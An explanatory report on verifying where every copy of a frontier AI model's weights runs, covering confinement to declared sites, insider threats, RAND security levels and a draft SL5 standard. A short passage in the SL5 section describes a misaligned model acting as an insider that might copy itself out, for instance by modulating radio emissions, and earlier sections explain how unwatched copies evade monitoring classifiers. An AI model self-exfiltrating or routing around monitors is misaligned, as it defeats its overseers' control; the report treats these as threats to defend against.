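# Knowing Every Running Copy of a Frontier AI Model: Confined Weights, Insiders and Foreign Verification

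## Why would anyone need to know where every copy of a model is running?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. A developer finds the weights through training. The program makes predictions on an enormous amount of data, and after each batch the developer's computers adjust the weights slightly to improve the next predictions. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can do it without the training data, the developer's staff or the developer's permission.

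A model's weights can be copied like any other file. Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A stored copy is the file or set of files that holds the weights, and it does nothing by itself. A running copy is the weights loaded on chips and producing outputs. Anyone with a stored copy can start as many running copies as the available chips allow.

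Governments have reason to track every running copy of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) if they want to set rules on what it may do and check that a rival follows them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, urged democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In such a check, the host is the company or state whose data centre is inspected, and the inspector is the foreign or international party inspecting it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls them the Prover and the Verifier.

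### Rules on training and rules on use

Most of the law so far concerns training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main regimes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26, and Britain's emerging voluntary code uses similar thresholds. None of these imposes any obligation on inference.

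An inspector can check a limit on training without finding every chip, because a large training run needs so many. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for instance 29,000 chips for a hundred days. A hundred chips that the inspector overlooked would need 79 years to finish that run on their own, but they could load a finished model of Llama's size in an afternoon.

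Checking a training limit is therefore a matter of accounting for chip-hours. The host declares what its chips did, the inspector confirms much of it, and the host passes if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still think this is difficult. A cheat could split a run among many small sites, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three every year, so the inspector's margin for error keeps shrinking. Even so, the inspector can leave some chip-hours unconfirmed. This is also true under much stricter proposals, such as the one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs so that nobody builds superintelligence too early.

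Some rules on use forbid a use outright, such as designing weapons. Others require a safeguard to run beside the model. The safeguard usually proposed is a classifier, a smaller program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and flags prohibited content. Scher and Thiergart sketch an international version in which country X writes the classifier and country Y has to run it. To protect Y's secrets, the classifier may send back only a verdict of "permitted" or "not permitted". Flagged exchanges could go to a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart guess that this arrangement would add less than a tenth to the cost of inference.

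Safety cases are another reason to track every copy. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, made before training or deploying a system, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument holds only for the setting it covers. For example, a developer with approval to use a model for its own AI research could not use that approval to have the model run a pharmaceutical company. In some safety cases, the developer concedes that the model could do serious harm and relies on the controls around it, so the argument fails for any copy running without those controls.

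A waiting period also restricts how a finished model is used, though it looks like a rule on development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for American legislation, including "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A rival state that made the same promise could break it from the first day by running another copy in a building nobody else knew about.

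There will probably be more rules of this kind. Ansari points out that developers increasingly gain capability at the inference stage, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari illustrates this with hypothetical figures: a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computation when it runs. If the direction is right, limits on training will govern less and less of what a model can do, and governments that want to govern the rest will have to address inference.

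### Two conditions, and why one missed copy is enough

For rules on how a model is used, Scher and Thiergart require that the inspector know of every running copy and that every known copy run under the intended oversight.

Oversight can work even if it misses most forbidden requests. If a classifier catches only one forbidden request in a hundred, and a user needs a thousand of them to finish the job, the chance that all thousand get through is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that each request is an independent draw, and a user who learns which phrasings get through will do better. Scher and Thiergart also argue that a violation worth committing takes many queries, and that the inspector needs to find only one.

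An inspector needs to know about every running copy of a model, because missing even one leaves its user unrestrained. If 10,000 copies are running and the inspector watches 9,999 of them, a classifier that never sees the requests sent to the remaining copy can't catch any of them, however many there are. Coverage of 99.99 per cent doesn't mean that only one forbidden request in 10,000 gets through, because people with something to hide will send all of theirs to the unwatched copy.

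For some purposes, a single hidden copy of a model hardly matters. If the worry is that a state will automate its whole research establishment, the violation would require thousands of copies running at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves smaller activities alone by limiting its survey of verification methods to the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, a threshold far above what a single copy would need.

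Even one undeclared copy is a concern, because whoever runs it normally has the weights too and can load them onto any other chips they get. The number of hidden copies then depends on the number of hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Some forbidden jobs, such as breaking into a particular computer network, may need only a few copies.

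Much current verification engineering deals with computers the inspector already knows about. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims a host might want to prove, such as that certain chips do only inference and no training, or that the model they serve is the one that passed its tests. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot system that taps the network traffic of a rack of NVIDIA chips and recomputes the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method, in which the inspector records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre and the host must later show that its declared work matches the record. The paper puts undeclared computers "fully outside of the scope". An inspector could use tools like these to learn a great deal about what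 happens in one data centre, but not to find out whether another exists.

### Confinement

Searching for every running copy of a model would be hopeless if a copy can hide in an ordinary server room. Scher and Thiergart start from the weights instead. No one can run the model without them, so if the weights exist in only a few places, the model can run only there. Confinement means keeping all stored and running copies inside a short list of declared sites, the data centres that the host has told the inspector hold the weights. Any copy elsewhere is undeclared, whether a thief took it or the owner kept it on purpose. Under confinement, the inspector only has to check what the chips at the declared sites are doing, instead of searching the world for copies. Scher and Thiergart mention other ways of locating copies, such as encrypting the weights so that only particular chips can read them,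 but judge confinement the most promising.

The argument for it rests on three premises.

1. A developer can confine the weights of a frontier model to a few sites.
2. Confinement holds against insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to the weights, the systems or the building.
3. A foreign party can verify both.

The premise about a few sites conflicts with how companies serve their models. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during inference, developers train on purpose-built, fairly uniform clusters but have to spread inference across rented chips, shared data centres and scattered locations. A company that confined its weights would give up some of that spread.

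Scher and Thiergart call for security against a wider range of insiders than companies usually consider. A company worries about an employee who might sell the weights, but an inspector also has to worry that the company, or the state behind it, could order an employee to make a copy and keep quiet. The security would have to work even against the people who pay for it, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries collaborate on it.

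Verification could fail even where security is perfect. Suppose a developer has kept every thief out and has never made a spare copy. A foreign inspector who sees the locks and guards learns that theft is hard, but not whether the developer copied the weights to another building the week before installing the locks. A cheating developer can show the same locks, so protecting weights against thieves is only part of proving to a rival that no hidden copy exists. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the general difficulties of verifying agreements on AI.

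### How feasible its proponents think it is

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of keeping model weights from leaving their data centres as "Medium", and estimate that it would take one to five years to design and implement. They say it needs very good security, probably with continuous monitoring, "but is otherwise straightforward".

"Medium" here means that the mechanism needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. The estimate also assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that, given such will, the thousands of people needed to carry out the work would be easy to find. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic, describe their estimates as quick and preliminary, and say they have low confidence in most of them. The one to five years would begin only when governments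 commit themselves, so the estimate is not a forecast that confinement will arrive by 2029.

It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same report, which concludes that security against the most capable states could take many years. That passage cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, whose scale of protection runs from SL1 (stops amateurs) to SL5 (might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states). An emergency effort might shorten the many years to five, but the report does not show that it would.

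Scher and Thiergart list strong security of model weights among the work that has to start early, and say it "may be the only chance to monitor inference". "Only" is too strong, because they describe several alternatives themselves, though they think most of those are harder. The case for starting early is more convincing, because once a copy of the weights gets out, no one can show that every copy made from it is gone, and good security would come too late for that model.

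Other researchers are no more confident about what is possible today. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, but only a large error would overturn a result of none out of twenty.

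Scher and Thiergart's rating dates from November 2024, and their June 2025 preprint repeats it. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's informal *Summary*, published in March 2026, keeps the claim that many policy goals may require monitoring every copy of a deployed AI. It calls this difficult but perhaps doable if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres, and gives no new rating or timetable. It mentions securing the weights only "from theft" and leaves out the requirement about insiders, so an owner could keep a spare copy and still meet the condition.

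## How many copies of a frontier model exist today, and where are they?

Developers don't publish how many copies of their models they keep. Simple arithmetic suggests that a popular model has thousands of copies running at any moment, and according to company documents, they run in data centres owned by several firms. Stored copies can be in even more places because they need only disk space.

### From the training run to the customer

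Copies accumulate before a model is finished. Chips fail often during a large training run, so the software regularly saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint, and the run resumes from the latest one after a failure. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it also stores running averages that the training method needs for every weight. A common format uses about 12 bytes per weight, or about 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Anyone who obtains a checkpoint can discard the averages and run the model. A checkpoint from late in training will be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a rule should count it as a copy.

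Once training ends, the developer backs up the weights and starts making variants. Compression rounds each weight to fewer bits, which shrinks the file by at least half but loses some quality. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material, such as legal documents. It can produce a second full set of weights, which is as much a copy as the first, or a small add-on file that works only with the original. Researchers also keep copies for their own work. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to move them back into data centres.

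Serving customers spreads the weights further. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic offered Claude in 2025 through its own interface, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and ran it on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Each type of chip needs its own optimisations. Anthropic said it held the different versions to "strict equivalence standards" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), but they still diverged that summer. A fault in the software that prepares models for Google's chips affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

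A rule's definition of a copy would have to cover any weights derived from the original that keep most of its abilities. A definition that required a bit-for-bit match would miss compressed versions and versions rearranged for another chip, even though both would do nearly everything the original can. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as "most", and a heavily compressed model could fall on either side of that line.

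The list of suppliers has grown since then. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that supply Anthropic with computing. The SpaceX agreement dates from May 2026 and covers two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). A rental contract doesn't prove that a particular model's weights are in a particular building, since a company could train in one place and serve from another. But the weights have to be present wherever the model is run for customers.

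### The briefcases at Los Alamos

Some copies go to sites the developer doesn't run. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3 (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

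By late August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network, and researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories shared the machine, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

This was an authorised delivery with good physical protection, which looks like a sensible precaution against thieves but would be awkward for an inspector. The weights travelled by hand, so a device monitoring OpenAI's network connections would not have recorded the transfer. A Chinese inspector who wanted to see every copy of o3 would have had to enter a nuclear weapons laboratory. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities because inspections there could expose unrelated secrets. They rate the feasibility of that separation as "High" and think it would take one to two years.

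The rating covers the technical work. To comply, the United States would have to take its best models away from the people who maintain its nuclear arsenal or win an exemption for them. No outsider could tell how many copies were running at an exempted site, or for what purpose.

### Thousands of running copies, a short list of sites

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), would take up one terabyte. That file would fit on one portable drive, as Llama 3.1's does. The trillion is a convenient round number, because developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models.

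To run the model at a useful speed, the operator loads the weights into the chips' own memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,000 gigabytes of weights need 13 chips. H100s usually come eight to a server, and two servers, or 16 chips, leave 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can therefore hold 6,250 running copies. At the same ratio, Venado's 2,560 chips could hold 160.

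These figures depend on the hardware. Some newer NVIDIA chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the model, and 100,000 of them can hold 25,000 copies. With compression to 4 bits per weight, two chips are enough, and the same 100,000 can hold 50,000 copies. Operators also load more copies when demand rises and reassign the chips when it falls, so an inspector's count would be out of date within hours.

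The number of copies hardly matters to an inspector, who needs to count sites and exits instead. An exit is any route by which a terabyte can leave a site: a network link, a drive in someone's bag, or a failed disk on its way back to the manufacturer. All 6,250 copies in one building share the same doors and network cables, so starting another thousand there gives the inspector no new place to watch. One copy on a laptop in another city is a bigger problem than all of them together, because each new site adds its own exits, staff and contractors.

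The number of sites also depends on how a company uses its model. In June 2026, Anthropic had not widely released its model Mythos and was using it with partners to find and close security vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Partners can use a model over a network connection without receiving the weights, so such an arrangement needs no extra sites.

A model that a company keeps for its own research may occupy as many chips as a public one, but the company has less reason to run it in distant data centres. The usual reason for placing inference near customers, given in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), is to cut delay and the cost of moving data. Location matters much less for training, and research use is similar. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond,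 so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second. That delay can be annoying in a spoken conversation, but it makes no difference when an AI agent works on a problem for an hour.

So confining a model looks much more practical before release than after. Some rules that would need confinement, such as waiting periods, apply before release. But researchers change an unreleased model all the time, and each change can leave behind another checkpoint, sometimes on somebody's laptop.

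### Where a site begins and ends

A list of sites is of little use to an inspector who can't tell where each one ends. Many companies rent racks in shared buildings, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put colocation at more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. The share of capacity matters more for frontier models, which need big clusters. It suggests that a developer could have a building to itself if it wanted, but vacancies in shared buildings are near zero, so many tenants take whatever space they can get.

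An American developer's servers may stand inches from a Chinese tenant's in a shared building. Short-term contractors come and go to swap parts, and landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor. Shah and Feldman worry that a neighbour could spy by planting a device or replacing a component, though they don't cite a case in which someone stole weights this way. An inspector would first have to decide what counts as the site, which has no obvious boundary. If it is the whole building, every other tenant has to accept inspection, and if it is a locked room inside, the inspector has to trace every cable that crosses the wall.

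Scher and Thiergart would reserve data centres for AI work alone. In their example, an inspector tries to judge what the chips are doing from a building's electricity use, but can't if other kinds of power-hungry machines share the supply. They rate this as "High" as well, again with one to two years of work. This restriction wouldn't settle a case like Colossus, where the landlord, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models. A building used only for AI can still hold two competitors, and both would have to let the inspector in. Either the landlord or the tenant can also end their contract on 90 days' notice, so the list of declared sites could change several times a year. After each move, someone would have to check what remained on the old drives.

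A U.S. Commerce Department rule of January 2025 came close to setting part of this boundary in law. It restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep weights on servers separate from those holding other companies' data. Shah and Feldman call the rule effectively dead.

Putting a data centre abroad involves another government. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings points out that a host country may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's declared sites, Chinese inspectors could enter an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi only if the Emirates agreed. The Emirates could also, in principle,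 order the operator to hand over the weights, which would create a copy that neither party to the agreement had made.

Foreign sites can also be dangerous. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and the fire-suppression systems added water damage. Brookings describes the attack in terms of lost computing capacity. An inspector would also worry about tracking copies, because operators who rescue equipment from a burning building and restart its work elsewhere are moving stored copies in a hurry, and their records from that day would be hard to trust.

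Developers could still use foreign or shared sites for some models. Brookings suggests asking which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. A developer could keep the weights of its most restricted model in single-occupant buildings in its home country and serve older models from anywhere. This would reduce the capacity available for the restricted model. A company that rents from four suppliers at once is probably short of chips, so a rule that excluded half its buildings would hurt it.

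### Models that anyone can download

Confinement no longer works once a developer publishes the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, whose benchmark scores reportedly matched those of Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its "Head of Strategic Futures", called open release a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so Ball was criticising a competitor's business model. But his complaint is correct about counting copies, because each download of Kimi K3 is a full copy and no inspector will ever find them all.

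A rule that depends on knowing every copy of a model can therefore apply only until the model's weights are public. Governments would have to agree to ban publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, or accept that their rules on use will lapse when the weights are released.

Downloadable models also limit how long confining a closed model is worthwhile. Ball judged Kimi K3 about level, for programming tasks, with the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which puts downloadable models roughly four to six months behind closed ones. If the gap stays that small, two governments could guard a model perfectly and still find an equally capable one free on the internet within a year. The gap is wider for models that companies haven't released, and it could grow if China stopped allowing downloadable releases, which Ball was surprised it still allowed.

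### Models that learned from another model's answers

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, without using the original model's weights.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of extracting output from US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop quotes the claim that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development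 strategy".

The agencies are security services describing their own side's competitor, and "core" is their judgement. Ball, who also has no commercial reason to flatter Moonshot, didn't think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. There is much less doubt that distillation happens on a large scale. According to Just Security, Anthropic had already reported that three of the same companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach.

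The volume of data is small too. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so ten billion tokens come to 40 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth of the file for a trillion-weight model. The tokens leave in the model's answers, which the developer has to let out because they are the product, so perfect confinement of the weights would not have stopped any of these campaigns.

For the purposes of a rule, a distilled model isn't a copy. It has different weights and often a different design, so an inspector comparing the two files would find no match. It may also be worse than the original at work that published tests leave out, even if it matches the original on those tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses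 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

It makes more sense to treat a distilled model as a new model than as a copy. If tests show that it is capable enough to fall under the rule, its owner has to declare its sites like anyone else. The rule exists to control what models do, and a distilled model that can design the same weapon is just as dangerous as a copy, but calling it a copy wouldn't help anyone find it. To apply that label, the parties would first have to agree on whether distillation explained a given model's abilities, and the dispute over Kimi K3 suggests that they wouldn't.

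### Models rebuilt from leaked methods

A rival can also train an equivalent model without the weights or the outputs, using knowledge of how the developer built the original. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), bases its analysis on input from 20 experts and identifies 44 ways an adversary might obtain such knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from a model's basic architecture to ways of cleaning its training data.

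A developer can gather its weights onto a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads, and the most valuable ones are often short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an overheard phone call could have given away the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but benefiting from a stolen insight requires training a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an insight can be worth more than any single model to an adversary with those resources, because it also improves every later model.

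A model rebuilt in this way isn't a copy either, and a rule that treated it as one would be unworkable, because researchers often arrive at the same idea independently. Rebuilding requires a new training run, so it falls under limits on training. Confining the weights also helps a little, because a thief who studies them can work out some of the methods used to produce them.

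## What would it take to confine weights to a few sites, and how close are companies?

A company that wants its weights in only a few buildings has to keep thieves out and stop its own staff from leaving copies elsewhere. People discussing how well companies do this mostly use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists.

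They concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip most of the cost of developing the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while inference cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas because the files are large and few jobs require reading them directly. Even so, by RAND's count, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irretrievably by 2024.

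### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary computer attacks, which involve running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, or bypassing it. Three more cover eavesdropping and access to networks the company believes are closed, physical intrusion (from a planted device to a military takeover), and tampering with what the company buys. The eighth, human intelligence, includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The ninth is attacks specific to AI, where RAND includes distillation because it treats mimicking a model as a kind of theft.

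The attackers fall into five classes, from amateurs to the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals would have no reason to guard against them.

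Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A defensive measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents, and every higher level includes it too.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login, encryption where practicable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage on servers only, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies on the company's network |
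| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, defences against leaked signals, eight independent layers |

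Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, uses chip features to keep data encrypted or isolated during use and to report which code is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

SL4 requires a different kind of protection as well as more of it. Up to SL3, a company can rely on carefully written software and ordinary hardware. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts either at the critical points, so the company has to build the most important limits into specialised devices and may have to change how it lays out its data centres.

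Confinement starts much lower, at SL2, where RAND wants a company to gather all its copies on a limited number of monitored systems. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. If a company secures a model at SL5 but leaves a late checkpoint on a poorly protected research server, a thief will take the checkpoint. A model's security level therefore means little unless it describes the worst-guarded copy.

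The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views. Public evidence can't do much to settle the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the big state attacks they knew of had never become public. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

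RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to take the weights in secret, so its security levels don't cover an owner who deliberately makes a spare copy.

### A design for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design so far. Version 0.1 came out in March, and the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind it, updated the text in June. Thiergart co-leads the task force and co-wrote the 2024 report that rated the feasibility of confinement as "Medium", so two of the main sources on whether confinement is feasible are not independent of each other.

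The attacker in this design is a state operation equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk, and builds on a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. It includes only measures that a company has to plan years ahead. A complete standard would add most of the controls from existing high-security rules. The task force wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

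Under the draft, the company runs a separate network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. That network contains weight enclaves, smaller groups of machines that hold the protected models and do everything that needs direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internals. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave, on confined machines in the wider network.

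Each enclave has to sit in one physical facility, but a company may have several enclaves in different places, and the draft sets no maximum. An agreement that depends on counting copies would have to add one. The draft also bars direct network links between enclaves, so anything too big for the outgoing data limit has to be carried between them on encrypted drives, much as o3 was taken to Los Alamos.

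Those drives would be harder for an inspector to check than the network cables. If a company trains one model at two sites, the sites have to exchange gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative possibility of exchanging them once a day on physical media. There is one gradient for every weight, so a full set can be as large as the model. An inspector who watched an encrypted drive leave the building couldn't tell whether it held gradients or the weights.

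For all other traffic, hardware at the enclave's boundary caps how much data can go out. The weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a low cap can let the answers through while making theft of the weights very slow. The cap should work even if an attacker has beaten every other defence and nobody has noticed. The draft doesn't set the cap's size, which depends on the model. One suggestion for reducing outgoing data is to remove the model's written reasoning and send only the final answer, but a monitor outside the enclave would then have less to check. RAND's experts had argued heatedly over such caps. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and ruinous to it.

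Traffic between facilities on the wider network passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose it. Thiergart and colleagues add that NSA-certified devices may be preferable where the government is willing to help. A Chinese inspector would probably object to NSA-certified devices at the boundary of an American data centre.

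The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell. There are no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Shielding contains the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a skilled listener can sometimes extract secrets. The racks inside an enclave have their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

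The shielding has a second purpose, because an advanced model might be able to send messages out of the building by deliberately varying these signals. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider that might try to copy itself out. This version has no measures specifically against that, though most defences against spies would also help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists the security of model weights among the company's barriers against misaligned behaviour by its own models. An escaped model would be about the worst case for an inspector, because even the host might not know the extra copy existed.

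The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one from the highest level. The company rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months. But a private employer can use only the sources the law allows, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such vetting can ever be good enough without the government.

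Supply-chain rules extend to the suppliers' own subcontractors. The company inspects critical parts for tampering, using X-rays and other methods, and tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting delivery. It also holds incoming data in a separate staging area until software, and sometimes a person, has screened it, because a poisoned training document can do as much damage as a tampered cable. No one yet knows how to screen data reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

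### What has to start years ahead

The chips will probably take the longest. SL5 needs AI chips that can shut out the rest of the computer, encrypt traffic between chips, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Chip makers have to design these features in before production, so an AI developer has to persuade one to include them years before delivery. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have some of these features, but they depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial guarantees of this kind exclude physical attacks. A company that started asking in 2028 would be too late for a 2029 deadline.

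Buildings also take years to complete, and shielding should be installed during construction. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, similarly concludes that including security from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and that some features have to be included from the start. Companies are building data centres faster than ever, so many of the sites that will run frontier models in 2029 are already under construction or being planned. If developers don't seek SL5 until then, they may find that only a few of their buildings can qualify, which would also keep the number of sites small.

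Staffing is the third slow step, because a company has to find people willing to accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on later employment, and then vet them. Some American states limit how far an employer may monitor its workers, and the draft leaves open how the scheme would work in California, where several leading developers are headquartered.

According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force has begun prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The RAND study, on which Nevo was first author, had already concluded that companies would probably not reach SL5 alone.

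An inspector would also want independent certification of the result, which takes time. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves its buildings, whereas the government approves classified rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and a rival government is unlikely to think it does.

### Where companies stand

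In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3, while a few advanced ones might have started on SL4 and some were at a much lower level. This was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their level. In the same talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. But RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for storing weights only on servers, so some companies were probably further from SL2 than the estimate suggests.

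That estimate is now a year and a half old. Most of the newer evidence is company promises, and Anthropic's have changed a good deal. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned in October 2024, many of which resemble RAND's SL3. Several people would have to approve any access to the weights, permission would be temporary, researchers would get tools that didn't require direct access, and fake weight files would serve as bait for intruders. The company says many of these measures were already in place. In May 2025, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders.

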